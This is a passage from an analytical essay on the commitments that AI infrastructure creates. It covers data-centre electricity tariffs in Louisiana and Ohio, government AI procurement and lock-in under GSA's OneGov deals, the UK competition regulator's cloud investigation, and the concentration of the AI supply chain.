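The commission plans to vote on the seven plants on 16 December. *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that local groups have asked a judge to stop the vote because, they say, the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public. The commissioners can still reject the seven plants, and the first three do not oblige them to approve any others. But if they refuse now, Louisiana could lose an expansion of a project that it has already supported with land, tax breaks and a power supply. This is some evidence for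 the third premise, that one commitment makes the next more likely.

### Ohio demands firmer promises

While Louisiana's commission considered one very large customer at a time, Ohio's wrote a large-load tariff, a published set of prices and conditions for very large customers, that covers all new data centres above 25 megawatts. AEP Ohio, the utility that requested the tariff, had stopped accepting new data centres in 2023, citing grid limits and soaring demand forecasts.

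AEP Ohio mainly delivers electricity that other companies generate, so its tariff protects other customers from paying for unused lines and substations rather than unused power stations. The state commission approved the tariff in July 2025, with the support of its own staff and the official who represents consumers, and rejected a rival proposal that data-centre companies favoured, EPRI, an electricity research institute, reports. The law firm Vorys describes the main terms:

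- **Minimum bill.** The customer pays for up to 85 per cent of the capacity in its contract, even if it uses less. The previous tariff required 65 per cent.
- **Term.** The customer may take up to four years to reach full demand and must then stay for at least eight more.
- **Exit fee.** A customer that leaves early owes three years of minimum charges.

Suppose a data centre reserves 100 megawatts at $10,000 per megawatt a month but uses only 40. It still pays for 85, or $10.2 million a year. If the tariff allows it to leave five years early, it pays an exit fee of $30.6 million instead of the $51 million it would have owed by staying. If $45 million of the cost of its power lines is still unpaid and nobody else needs them, the fee covers only part of that cost, and other customers pay the remaining $14.4 million.

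Many proposals disappeared once developers had to make these promises. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* gives the figures the utility reported in February 2026.

| Stage | Capacity in megawatts |
|---|---|
| Interest before the tariff | More than 30,000 |
| Formal requests for a study | 13,023 |
| Contracts signed under the tariff | 5,642 |
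| Contracts signed before the tariff | 12,219 |

AEP Ohio said the tariff had filtered out speculative projects, as intended, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). This is plausible, because a developer in a hurry may ask several utilities for power and build in only one place. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), a policy brief critical of the tariff, warns that the terms will drive real projects to other states. The totals don't show which account is right, because a project drops out of them whether its developer never meant to build or moved to Indiana.

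Even the reduced forecasts may be too high. After AEP Ohio cut its estimate of data centre demand to 13 gigawatts, Ohio manufacturers said it was still at least 3.3 gigawatts too large, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. The manufacturers have a direct interest, since every customer helps pay if planners overbuild the grid.

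The tariff also applies only to contracts signed after it took effect, so more than two thirds of the capacity under contract is exempt from the new terms. Earlier customers may have given other guarantees, but the 85 per cent minimum doesn't apply to them.

States are still moving in different directions. *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) reports that Ohio's legislators were reconsidering in March 2026 how the state plans its grid, partly because of the tariff's results. Louisiana has spent the year speeding up approvals. Mississippi had already gone further and removed its regulators' authority to review contracts between a utility and a data centre.

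### Are households already paying?

Martin and Peskoe argue that other electricity customers are probably subsidising data centres now, even while the data centres are open and paying their bills. They reviewed nearly 50 regulatory proceedings and concluded that regulators cannot verify utilities' assurances that this is not happening.

One problem is the special contract, in which a utility negotiates a price with a single customer. If a data centre costs $100 million a year to serve but pays only $80 million, the utility can try to recover the other $20 million from its other customers the next time it raises prices. Commissions often keep these contracts confidential and approve them in short orders, with few outsiders taking part. Experts also disagree about how to calculate the cost of serving one customer, so a utility can choose a method that makes its deal look fair.

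A utility may deliberately shift costs from one customer to others. Documents from a lawsuit show that Duke Energy offered one large customer a discount worth $325 million and planned to "shift the cost of the discount" to its other customers. That customer was not a data centre, so the case is evidence of why and how a utility might shift costs, but not of what data centres pay.

Costs can also shift to households without anybody hiding them. In 2023 PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Chicago and south to North Carolina, approved $5 billion of new power lines, largely because of data centres in Virginia. Under PJM's federally approved formula, utilities in Maryland must pay about a tenth. Maryland's own formulas assign an average of 66 per cent of such costs to households, which would come to about $330 million. Those households may get a more reliable grid, but they did not create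 the need for most of the lines.

A data centre can also lower its bill by running its own generators during the few hours when demand on the grid is highest, because many utilities base part of the bill on how much power a customer draws from the grid in those hours. If the utility has already built enough lines to serve the data centre at full power, other customers must cover more of the cost of those lines.

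Utilities reply that large customers help everyone by spreading fixed costs over more sales. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 million megawatt-hours, at an average of $100 each. A data centre then buys another 5 million. If serving it adds $300 million a year, the average falls to about $87 and everyone can gain. If serving it adds $700 million, the average rises to about $113. The utilities are right when the new equipment costs less per megawatt-hour than the old, which is more likely where the grid has spare capacity than where it needs new power stations.

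The benefit also lasts only while the data centre stays. In the cheaper case, if it left and nobody replaced it, the original customers would pay $130 per megawatt-hour, compared with $100 before it arrived. Entergy, which will earn a return on the plants, forecasts $2.65 billion in benefits, and that figure therefore depends partly on how long Meta remains.

Martin and Peskoe do not estimate the total subsidy, and they accept that a data centre could in theory pay too much. Their evidence justifies being suspicious of secret contracts, but it does not show that the average data centre raises other people's bills.

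They also report that one Indiana utility estimated it might spend $17 billion on power stations for data centres and proposed 20-year contracts to pay for them. Amazon objected that data centres would bear nearly all the risk while the utility kept the profit. Amazon was protecting its own interests, but it had a point. Contracts and tariffs mostly divide a possible loss between the data centre and other customers, although the utility's shareholders could bear some of it too.

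### A nuclear plant without captive customers

A company can instead buy electricity from a power producer that has no captive customers to charge. In September 2024 Constellation, the largest owner of US nuclear plants, announced a power-purchase agreement under which Microsoft will buy the output of an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 20 years. The reactor had closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and Constellation decided to reopen it because of the agreement.

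Martin and Peskoe cite an analysts' estimate that Microsoft will pay $110 to $115 per megawatt-hour. If the reactor runs 90 per cent of the time, that comes to about $740 million a year, or nearly $15 billion over the contract. If Microsoft stopped paying and the market price were $50, Constellation's revenue from the reactor would fall to about $330 million a year. Its shareholders would bear the loss, because no commission could add it to household bills.

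| | Entergy and Laidley | Microsoft and Constellation |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Three new gas plants | One reopened reactor |
| Length of contract | 15 years, with possible extensions to 30 | 20 years |
| Who would pay if the buyer left | The buyer's guarantors up to a limit, then probably other customers | Constellation's shareholders, after any payment from Microsoft |

In November 2025, the US Department of Energy lent Constellation $1 billion towards the restart, so taxpayers could still lose money if the company failed. But the amount at risk is limited, and the department knows how much it is.

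Reopening a reactor adds electricity to the market, but connecting a data centre directly to a reactor that already runs can take electricity away from everyone else. PJM's independent market monitor, who oversees competition in its markets, warned that if every nuclear plant in the region made such a deal, the effect on the grid and prices would be "extreme". Exelon, a utility that owns power lines, estimated that a single deal could shift between $58 million and $140 million of grid charges to other customers. Constellation called this a "phantom" cost, arguing that customers would lose only a price cut they might otherwise have received. In December 2025 federal regulators ordered PJM to write clearer rules for data centres next to power plants.

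### Does private power free the public from the bill?

Martin and Peskoe prefer to protect other customers by separating data centres completely from the utility's grid. If a data centre has its own power station and no grid connection, the utility builds nothing for it and other customers have no stranded costs to pay. State monopoly laws sometimes prevent this, for example by forbidding a power company to sell electricity directly to a neighbouring data centre.

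Many developers are trying to supply at least some of their own power, mostly with gas. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centres, enough for 65 per cent of American homes. It also counts 200 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants planned for the grid, many of them because of data centres.

Developers will probably not build all 177 gigawatts of dedicated gas plants. In Ohio, less than a fifth of the early interest turned into contracts under the new tariff. If developers completed the same share of the gas plants, they would build about 33 gigawatts. That figure is only an illustration, because a company that has ordered its own turbines may be more serious than one that has asked a utility about a connection. Anthropic, for instance, has committed $3.4 billion to 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators.

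With a private plant, the owner and its lenders bear the construction cost, including any overrun. If demand for AI collapses, they can close the plant or sell the equipment without charging other electricity customers for the loss. This removes the most direct public commitment, provided that the data centre is really separate from the grid. If it keeps a grid connection as a backup, the utility may still need to hold capacity ready in case the private generators fail, and someone has to pay for that capacity.

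Fuel is harder to separate because data centres buy gas in the same market as households that heat with it and utilities that burn it. If developers built all 177 gigawatts and ran the plants 60 per cent of the time, they would burn roughly a fifth as much gas as the whole country uses today. Prices would probably rise until producers drilled enough new wells. A family could then pay more because of a data centre in another state, even if no power line connected them.

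Gas plants also need pipelines, which are expensive and hard to use for anything else. IEEFA's *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026), a report summary from an energy research institute, predicts that the ten Louisiana plants will require new pipelines. A pipeline company faces the same danger as the utility in the hold-up example, so it will want long contracts before it builds. The risk stays private if a data centre signs such a contract for itself, but the public takes it on if a utility signs and passes the cost to its customers.

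Pollution from supplying data centres affects people who are not party to the electricity deals. Better Data Center Project estimates that supplying Anthropic's known US sites could emit 17 million to 38 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028, which would raise emissions from US electricity by 1.1 to 2.5 per cent. The estimate assumes that gas and coal plants would increase their output to meet the extra demand on the grid, so it would be lower if new clean supply met some of that demand. About four fifths of the private generation at these sites would come from simple turbines and engines, which pollute more per unit of electricity than the combined-cycle plants Entergy is building.

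These emissions stop when the plant does, so they are not a commitment in the same sense as a 30-year bill. But a regulator may find it harder to shut a plant that is a data centre's only source of power. Closing it could shut down the data centre and every service that depends on it, whereas closing a dirty plant on a shared grid may mean running another for longer.

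## How hard is it for governments to leave the AI platforms they adopt?

A public agency can choose its AI supplier, at least at the start. In 2025, that choice cost US federal agencies almost nothing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, offered each agency ChatGPT for $1 under its OneGov programme (GSA, 2025). Six days later, GSA announced that Anthropic would supply Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google offered its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency.

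By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI tools, giving about 3.4 million people access, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. An agency could drop a tool in the first week and lose only a dollar, but leaving a year later could cost much more, although the contract terms had not changed.

### From trial to dependence

Agencies tend to become dependent through a series of steps, and officials sign for only some of them.

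| Step | Does anyone sign? | What it adds to the cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Trial at a low price | Yes, a small order | Almost nothing |
| Security approval | Yes, an official accepts the risk | A rival product needs approval too |
| Connection to records and workflows | For large links, but staff make many small ones themselves | Someone must rebuild each link |
| Training and new habits | For the training budget, but not for the habits | Staff must relearn tasks and may lose saved work |
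| Loss of the old system | For switching off the software, but not for the loss of people who knew how to use it | The agency has nothing to fall back on |
| Renewal | Yes, a new order | The earlier steps continue for another term |

An agency's first order for an AI platform commits it to very little, but by the time the contract is renewed, the agency may no longer be able to work properly without the platform. Most of the difficulty of leaving builds up in between, so an agency can become dependent without anyone deciding that it should.

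Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, calls this behavioural lock-in. She told a webinar that she would weep if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects. FedScoop also cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27 per cent of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved, so some staff may keep using a popular tool unofficially after their agency cancels it. But the same figure suggests that many officials can pick up a new AI tool without formal training, which should make switching easier.

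A supplier can profit by charging a low price at first. Suppose an AI service normally costs an agency $2 million a year, and moving to a rival after the first year would cost $3 million. A supplier that gives away the first year forgoes $2 million, but over the next contract it can charge up to $3 million more than its rival before the agency would save money by switching. Under US procurement rules, officials must guard against this practice, known as "buying in". The agency's best protection is to agree on the later price before the free year begins, while the supplier is still trying to win its business.

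Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about the two towns suggests that competition could solve this problem. If several suppliers expect to earn the extra $3 million, they should compete for the agency by raising the early discount until it is worth about as much. The agency would then lose nothing overall. But the officials who benefit from the discount may have left before the renewal, and their successors would have to find the money for it.

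### What happened when the offers ran out

The original offers began to expire in September 2026. Tillipman had predicted that agencies' bargaining power "will not survive renewal", and said that before then they should secure terms and prepare to walk away. GSA's Laura Stanton, by contrast, argued that agencies lose leverage when they buy separately, and that OneGov brings the whole government's buying power to one negotiation.

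| Supplier | Offer in 2025 | Terms in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50 per cent off usage until the end of 2028, with no minimum |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40 per cent off usage, with no minimum |
| Google | 47 cents per agency | The same price until 28 February 2027 |

When GSA announced the OpenAI renewal, it said agencies would pay no fee for access to the platform. OpenAI also waived a monthly licence fee of $15 per user, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) gives the terms for Claude. Will (2026) reports in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that Google has extended its offer twice, even though its reseller had told customers they would have to renew at a per-user price.

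These terms are much looser than those Anthropic accepted from its own cloud suppliers. An agency that stops using ChatGPT or Claude tomorrow owes nothing more. The three companies also compete for the same customers, so the evidence so far supports Stanton's view of the government's leverage more than Tillipman's.

The new bills could still be large. OpenAI and Anthropic now charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. In a hypothetical agency with 10,000 staff, 9,500 each use $10 of ChatGPT a month at list prices, and the other 500 each use $400 a month running AI agents. At half price, the agency would pay $570,000 a year for the ordinary users and $1.2 million for the heavy users, compared with $1 in total the year before. The heavy users, one employee in twenty, would account for two thirds of the bill.

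Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, has warned of a pattern in which a few "power users" drive most of the cost. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits because costs can grow quickly. The announced discounts are percentages, so an agency's bill would also rise if the supplier raised its list prices.

GSA estimates that its AI agreements have saved $1.4 billion across roughly 3.5 million employees, or about $400 per employee. That probably overstates what agencies gained, because few would have bought AI for every employee at full price. But if $400 is close to the normal price of what staff now use, agencies may have to pay about that much per employee once the discounts end.

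The trial also showed suppliers how much each agency used their tools. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said in December 2025 that he expected suppliers to base renewal prices on that usage. He welcomed this as transparent, and it does make prices easier to check, but the usage data also shows each supplier which agencies would find it hardest to stop using its tools.

### A health department that wanted continuity

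The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. On 19 October 2026, with the $1 offer about to end, it published a notice that it intended to buy more from Anthropic without an open competition. According to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), the award would be limited and temporary, and the department planned to choose several suppliers later through a competitive process.

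HHS argued in a notice that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. Several companies sell products that do these things, but the department had defined the requirement as "continuity of the existing Claude deployment", which no rival can meet. Tillipman read the notice as an admission of dependence. In her view, if switching had become too troublesome or expensive after ten months, the department had negotiated badly despite many warnings.

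A short extension can be sensible if it keeps a service running while officials hold a proper competition. Eight days after the notice, GSA announced the new Claude terms, which have no minimum purchase. A temporary arrangement therefore does not have to leave HHS owing money for a service it no longer wants. The danger is that officials hold the competition late or write its requirements around the product their staff already use.

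The same department had already begun to replace Claude elsewhere. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, ran a chatbot called Elsa on Claude. Earlier in 2026, it began moving Elsa to Gemini after the Trump administration banned Anthropic's products across the government. HHS preferred to keep Claude when it was free to choose but began to leave when ordered to, which fits the distinction between being unable to change course and being unwilling to. However, the reports do not give the cost of moving Elsa, and an abrupt exit is not always practical. Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the military reportedly kept using Claude in operations in Iran even as the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

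### Replacing the model but not the system

How easily an agency can change AI suppliers depends on which part of the service it gets from them. In Elsa's case, the agency owns the chatbot and a supplier owns the model, so the agency can replace the model, test the new one's answers and adjust the instructions while staff keep using the same chatbot.

A data platform is much harder to replace than an AI model. Suppose a health service keeps 50 million patient records on one company's platform, which links patients, appointments and prescriptions in the company's own format. If a better model for summarising records appears, the health service may be able to connect it within weeks. To leave the platform, it must export the records, check that every link still works, rebuild the software that hospitals use each day and obtain security approval for the new system. Hospitals cannot close during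 the move, so it must run both platforms at once. If the old platform costs £40 million a year and the move takes eighteen months, the overlap alone costs £60 million.

The health service may have to pay this bill even if its contract has expired and it owns all its data. Owning the data entitles it to a copy, but the copy is of little use until another system can read it.

Security approval protects suppliers that already have it from new competitors. The new OpenAI discount covers versions of ChatGPT that run in environments approved under FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, and Google's deal includes cloud products approved at a high security level. An agency can therefore move between these two companies more easily than to a newcomer that has not yet been approved.

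An agency can make it easier to change models by placing a common platform between its staff and the suppliers. GSA runs one called USAi, which used to be free. It now charges agencies a platform fee on top of their usage, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). An agency that buys ChatGPT directly doesn't pay this fee, so each agency may save money by going straight to its preferred supplier. The government could then have too few users to support the platform that makes suppliers interchangeable.

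Gemini is easy to replace, but the agreement that provides it for 47 cents also gives agencies 20 per cent off Google's cloud services, which are harder to replace. An agency that tries Gemini and then moves its records to Google's cloud has made a much larger commitment.

A supplier that runs the surrounding system can also limit what a government does with a model. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon allows any lawful use, but OpenAI controls the safety systems and the design of the service, which runs only in the cloud (Tillipman, 2026). Tillipman argues that this control may restrict the military more in practice than the written limits Anthropic had asked for. A government that reads only the permitted uses could therefore overestimate its freedom. Tillipman considers the government's failure to secure audit rights and enough transparency a more serious problem than the wording on permitted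 use.

### What Britain's cloud investigation found

The best evidence on how often customers leave a cloud provider comes from the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched provider each year. At that rate, more than nine in ten would still be with their original provider after a decade. The switching figure covers businesses as well as public bodies, and ordinary cloud services as well as AI.

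The CMA concluded that technical and commercial barriers "lock customers into their initial choice of provider". A low switching rate alone does not prove this, because few people change a service they like, but the CMA also had other evidence. Many customers told it that the costs of switching outweighed the benefits. Microsoft and Amazon each held between 30 and 40 per cent of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in 2024, far ahead of Google, and for years both had earned returns well above what their investors required. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and the CMA calculated that if prices were 5 per cent too high, they were overpaying by about £500 million a year.

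Microsoft and Amazon also appear to be the largest suppliers to the public sector. Public bodies in the UK must generally hold competitive tenders, but they can choose only from the suppliers in the market.

#### Are transfer fees the problem?

Cloud companies have traditionally charged customers an egress fee to move data out. The CMA's *Appendix M* estimates what each British customer of Microsoft, Amazon and Google would pay to leave. It multiplies the average amount of data the customer stored by the list price for moving it, then compares the result with the customer's annual spending. The CMA could not judge the effect of egress fees from what customers actually paid, because a fee high enough to stop them moving their data would bring in very little money.

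On average, a complete move would cost less than a tenth of one year's spending, or under 5 per cent a year when spread over a typical three-year contract. The smallest customers would pay proportionately more. For a small group, at most one in twenty, the fees would exceed 10 per cent of annual spending in each of the three years.

The companies thought that even these estimates were too high:

- **Discounts.** Microsoft and Amazon objected that many customers pay less than the list price. The CMA agreed that discounts would lower the estimates but found no reliable way to include them. Amazon's alternative calculation used only customers who had moved data, so it left out anyone whom the fees had deterred.
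- **Averages.** Both companies wanted to give more weight to customers who spend more, which would have lowered the average. The CMA refused because it wanted to know what customers of every size would face.
- **Complete moves.** Amazon said that a real customer might not move everything. The CMA replied that Amazon's own free-switching scheme required customers to remove all their data within 60 days.
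- **Free switching.** Both companies pointed out that they already waived the fees for customers who left completely. The CMA judged that these schemes did not materially change its conclusions.

Oracle, a smaller rival, complained that a percentage hides how shocking a bill could be when it runs to $10 million. The CMA kept the percentages because a $10 million bill affects a small customer very differently from a large one.

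Even if the companies are wrong on every point, data transfer fees of this size are unlikely to explain why so few customers leave. Suppose a public body spends £100,000 a year on cloud services, and would have to pay £10,000 to move its data and £120,000 to rewrite software that relies on features of its current cloud. Over three years, a rival would have to be 43 per cent cheaper to make the move worthwhile, or 40 per cent cheaper if there were no transfer fee. The fee matters much more to an organisation that stores a huge archive and runs little software.

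Customers' accounts are an imperfect guide to which barrier matters most. The CMA's *Appendix O* cautions that some customers may not name transfer fees as decisive even though the fees affected what they did. For example, a customer that has already given up on switching because of the software may never ask what it would cost to move its data.

#### Microsoft's licences

Many organisations run their own systems on Microsoft products such as Windows Server and the database program SQL Server. They can use these on Amazon's or Google's cloud, but then Amazon or Google must pay Microsoft for the software. The CMA found that this wholesale price was sometimes higher than the retail price Microsoft charged customers on its own cloud, Azure.

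If Microsoft charges Amazon £110 for a licence and an Azure customer £100, Amazon must provide the computing for £10 less than Microsoft to match the total price. A public body that would never consider replacing its Microsoft software may therefore be drawn to Microsoft's cloud as well. The CMA found that customers used some Microsoft software products disproportionately on Azure.

The CMA did not object to every commitment it examined. Many cloud customers accept a minimum spend in return for a discount, and the CMA found that rivals could still compete profitably for their business. It also concluded that the free credits cloud companies give new customers were not harming competition at the time. Such contracts and credits can make leaving more expensive without shutting rivals out of the market.

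#### What changed in 2026

The investigation ended with a recommendation that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and Amazon "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would have allowed it to impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the regulator instead accepted commitments from both companies. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), they agreed to write free switching into their British customers' contracts. Customers will have at least 180 days to move and can qualify by moving a single service. Both companies will also connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. Kirkwood (2026) points out in *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* that these commitments are voluntary.

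The CMA had seen no material progress on licensing, so it decided to investigate Microsoft's business software from May, partly because Microsoft and others are building AI assistants into the programs that office workers already use. In 2025 the regulator had found that AI played only a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, though it expected that role to grow. If an assistant works best with one vendor's document, email and calendar programs, a choice of office software made decades ago may also determine the choice of AI.

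AI could also lower the technical barriers. The CMA expects coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, to reduce the engineering work of switching clouds, "at least to a degree". If they cut the £120,000 of rewriting in the earlier example to £30,000, and the transfer is free, a rival needs to be only 10 per cent cheaper. This would weaken the third premise, because each new application an agency built on its cloud would add less to the cost of leaving.

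### Deals with whole countries

A national government can make a much larger commitment than a single agency. OpenAI launched its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025 and later announced projects with governments or local companies in several parts of the world. In *The Future of AI Export Deals*, Leicht sorts these agreements by how much computing power they include. Stargate UAE was meant to provide enough chips for almost any purpose, and the Emirati company G42 hoped to serve the region and eventually train its own models. Stargate UK was much narrower, with the equivalent of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips set aside for particular public-sector uses. Other agreements covered only software.

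Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that such deals can benefit both governments and AI developers. Many governments underestimate how important AI will be, and a developer has the knowledge and motive to help them plan for it. The country gets a steadier supply of advanced AI than it would by buying subscriptions, and the developer gets a long-term customer as competing models become harder to tell apart. But a bad deal could leave a country with expensive computing that it cannot run or does not need.

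The developer's lasting advantage would come mainly from the infrastructure. Leicht doubts that software alone keeps customers for long, which agrees with the evidence from Elsa. A contract might require a national data centre to run only one developer's models. Without such a clause, the developer could achieve much the same by supplying chips designed for its own models. If those chips produce 100 answers an hour with the developer's model and only 60 with a rival's, each answer from the rival needs two thirds more computing time. The government could still switch, but doing so would be expensive. Leicht names Google as the company best placed to use this method, and sees OpenAI's work with Broadcom partly as an example of it.

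Many governments want "sovereign" AI, meaning a supply that no foreign company or state can use to put pressure on them. A system becomes less sovereign as its developer makes it harder to switch to another. Even a data centre on national soil needs maintenance and new models from abroad.

Leicht's claim that a country which buys a data centre is "largely stuck with it" seems too strong. The building and its power supply can serve any developer. The country can also change supplier each time it replaces ageing chips, if it still has the money and no contract forbids it.

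Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) argues that many states have dealt with both the United States and China for decades and will probably continue to, even though American companies and officials were presenting them with a choice between American and Chinese technology. AI was not yet widespread in May 2025, so governments had no obvious reason to choose one side. They had also become much more willing to challenge American technology companies than they had been twenty years earlier.

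According to the article, Europe will keep relying on American cloud companies, despite its attempts to build alternatives, and on other countries for semiconductors. The article recommends that governments demand open software and systems that work together, so that they can replace one part at a time. India and Brazil have shown that a country can build its own digital identity and payment systems for a fraction of what richer countries spent. But those systems need far less computing than advanced AI does, and the article says a shared public alternative in AI may be a "moonshot".

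Leicht and Chatham House disagree more about what a buyer is able to refuse than about the facts. A rich country can insist on general-purpose chips and several suppliers. Leicht advises a country without a large investment fund or abundant electricity to explain to developers why a deal would give them a lasting market advantage. Future dependence is part of what such a country offers, and a government that refuses to accept it may get no data centre.

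Hedging with a second supplier also costs money. Suppose one developer would serve a country for $500 million a year, while two would each do half the work for $300 million. Using both would cost an extra $100 million a year. That is good value if the country faces a one-in-five chance each year of an interruption that would cost it more than $500 million, and if the remaining supplier could take over. But it is a poor use of money if both developers rent their computing from the same cloud company, because a single failure or dispute could cut off both. A state that buys one American and one Chinese model has hedged against either government cutting off access, but it still depends on a single company if it keeps its records in that company's format.

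## Who gains power from these commitments, and did anyone choose that result?

A government that can choose among several AI models may find that all of them run on one company's chips. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration in each layer of the supply chain to find where such dependence is greatest, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to review mergers.

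The index squares each supplier's percentage share of a market and adds the results. Four equal suppliers score 2,500 (4 × 25²), and a monopoly scores 10,000. US agencies regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce that score.

| Market | Largest shares | Score | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
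| Use of AI models | One company, 19% | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | Three companies, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | Three companies, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | One company, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1 |
| Gallium | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1 |

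Concentration rises steeply from finished models to parts and raw materials. The parts include high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. The raw materials include gallium, a metal that some chips need. Akimitsu therefore concludes that most public debate about competition in AI concerns the least concentrated part of the industry.

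The rise from models to chips is convincing, but the two lowest scores probably understate how dependent customers are. Akimitsu took the model shares from one day's figures on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers choose a model for each request. Its users are therefore unusually free to switch, and the figures leave out customers such as an agency that buys ChatGPT directly for its staff. The cloud score is global, but in Britain, Microsoft's and Amazon's shares of 30 to 40 per cent each would alone produce a score between 1,800 and 3,200.

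The gallium score is not directly comparable with the others because it measures concentration among countries rather than companies. AI models are also concentrated by country. In Akimitsu's data for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones released 68, which gives a score of at least 4,000. Customers can therefore have many companies to choose from while two governments have authority over nearly all of them.

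### Where the computers are

Computing hardware is even more concentrated by country. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, reports that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, China 14 per cent and the European Union less than 5 per cent. The American and Chinese shares alone give a concentration score of about 5,800. Google by itself held roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

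Individual sites show a similar gap. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to identify the cooling units on its roofs. The size and number of these units indicate how much heat the buildings can shed, and so how much electricity their computers can use. Huawei's chip sales suggest which chips are installed there.

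Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a record of the site by the research group Epoch AI, projects that its computing power will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

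These figures show where the machines are, but their users may be elsewhere. The trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese companies' remote access to foreign clouds amounts to about a million H100s this year, twelve times the capacity of Horinger, and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. But companies can lose rented computing more easily than machines they own. According to Parekh (2026), in the technology newsletter *AI*, the US government and American AI companies moved in November to cut off Chinese firms' access to both rented and smuggled chips.

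### A large share is not yet power

A company with 90 per cent of a market has little power if its customers can do without the product or if others can quickly start making it. Even a supplier that nobody can replace may be unable to do much harm by raising its price because, as Akimitsu explains, the effect of a higher price depends on how much of the final cost the input represents.

Suppose gallium makes up 0.1 per cent of the cost of a chip. If its price rises tenfold, the chip costs only 0.9 per cent more. But if the chip cannot work without gallium, the supplier can stop production by refusing to sell any, and its power comes almost entirely from that ability.

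In 2023 China required export licences for gallium and germanium, and in 2024 it banned their export to the United States. The price of gallium outside China rose sharply.

Albert Hirschman, one of the two economists the index is named after, also wrote about this kind of power. According to Akimitsu's summary, he argued in a 1945 book that a large state can steer trade towards smaller partners and then exploit their dependence. Suppose a small country sells 60 per cent of its exports to a large neighbour, which gets only 2 per cent of its imports from the small country. Only the neighbour could end the trade without much pain, which gives it political influence even if it never carries out a threat.

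The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended this idea to networks in 2019. A state with authority over a central point in a network can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect, and watch what passes through, the panopticon effect. Cloud companies have a commercial version of both, because they can withhold computing from a customer and learn about its business.

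The U.S. government's control over chip exports is the clearest chokepoint in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A U.S. licensing decision could therefore speed up or delay China's access to that computing power by two or three years.

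Using a chokepoint also gives its victims a reason to find a way around it. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. Since China's controls began, companies have announced recovery projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, South Korea and elsewhere, none of which needs a new mine. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing ore streams could supply five times current gallium production.

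China is responding to American controls in the same way. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories increase their output. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up, so a chokepoint can last for years even if it isn't permanent.

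### Who could refuse whom?

Hirschman's test also applies to contracts between companies. In mid-2025, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, Microsoft could effectively block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. OpenAI's board could trigger a clause that would cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology.

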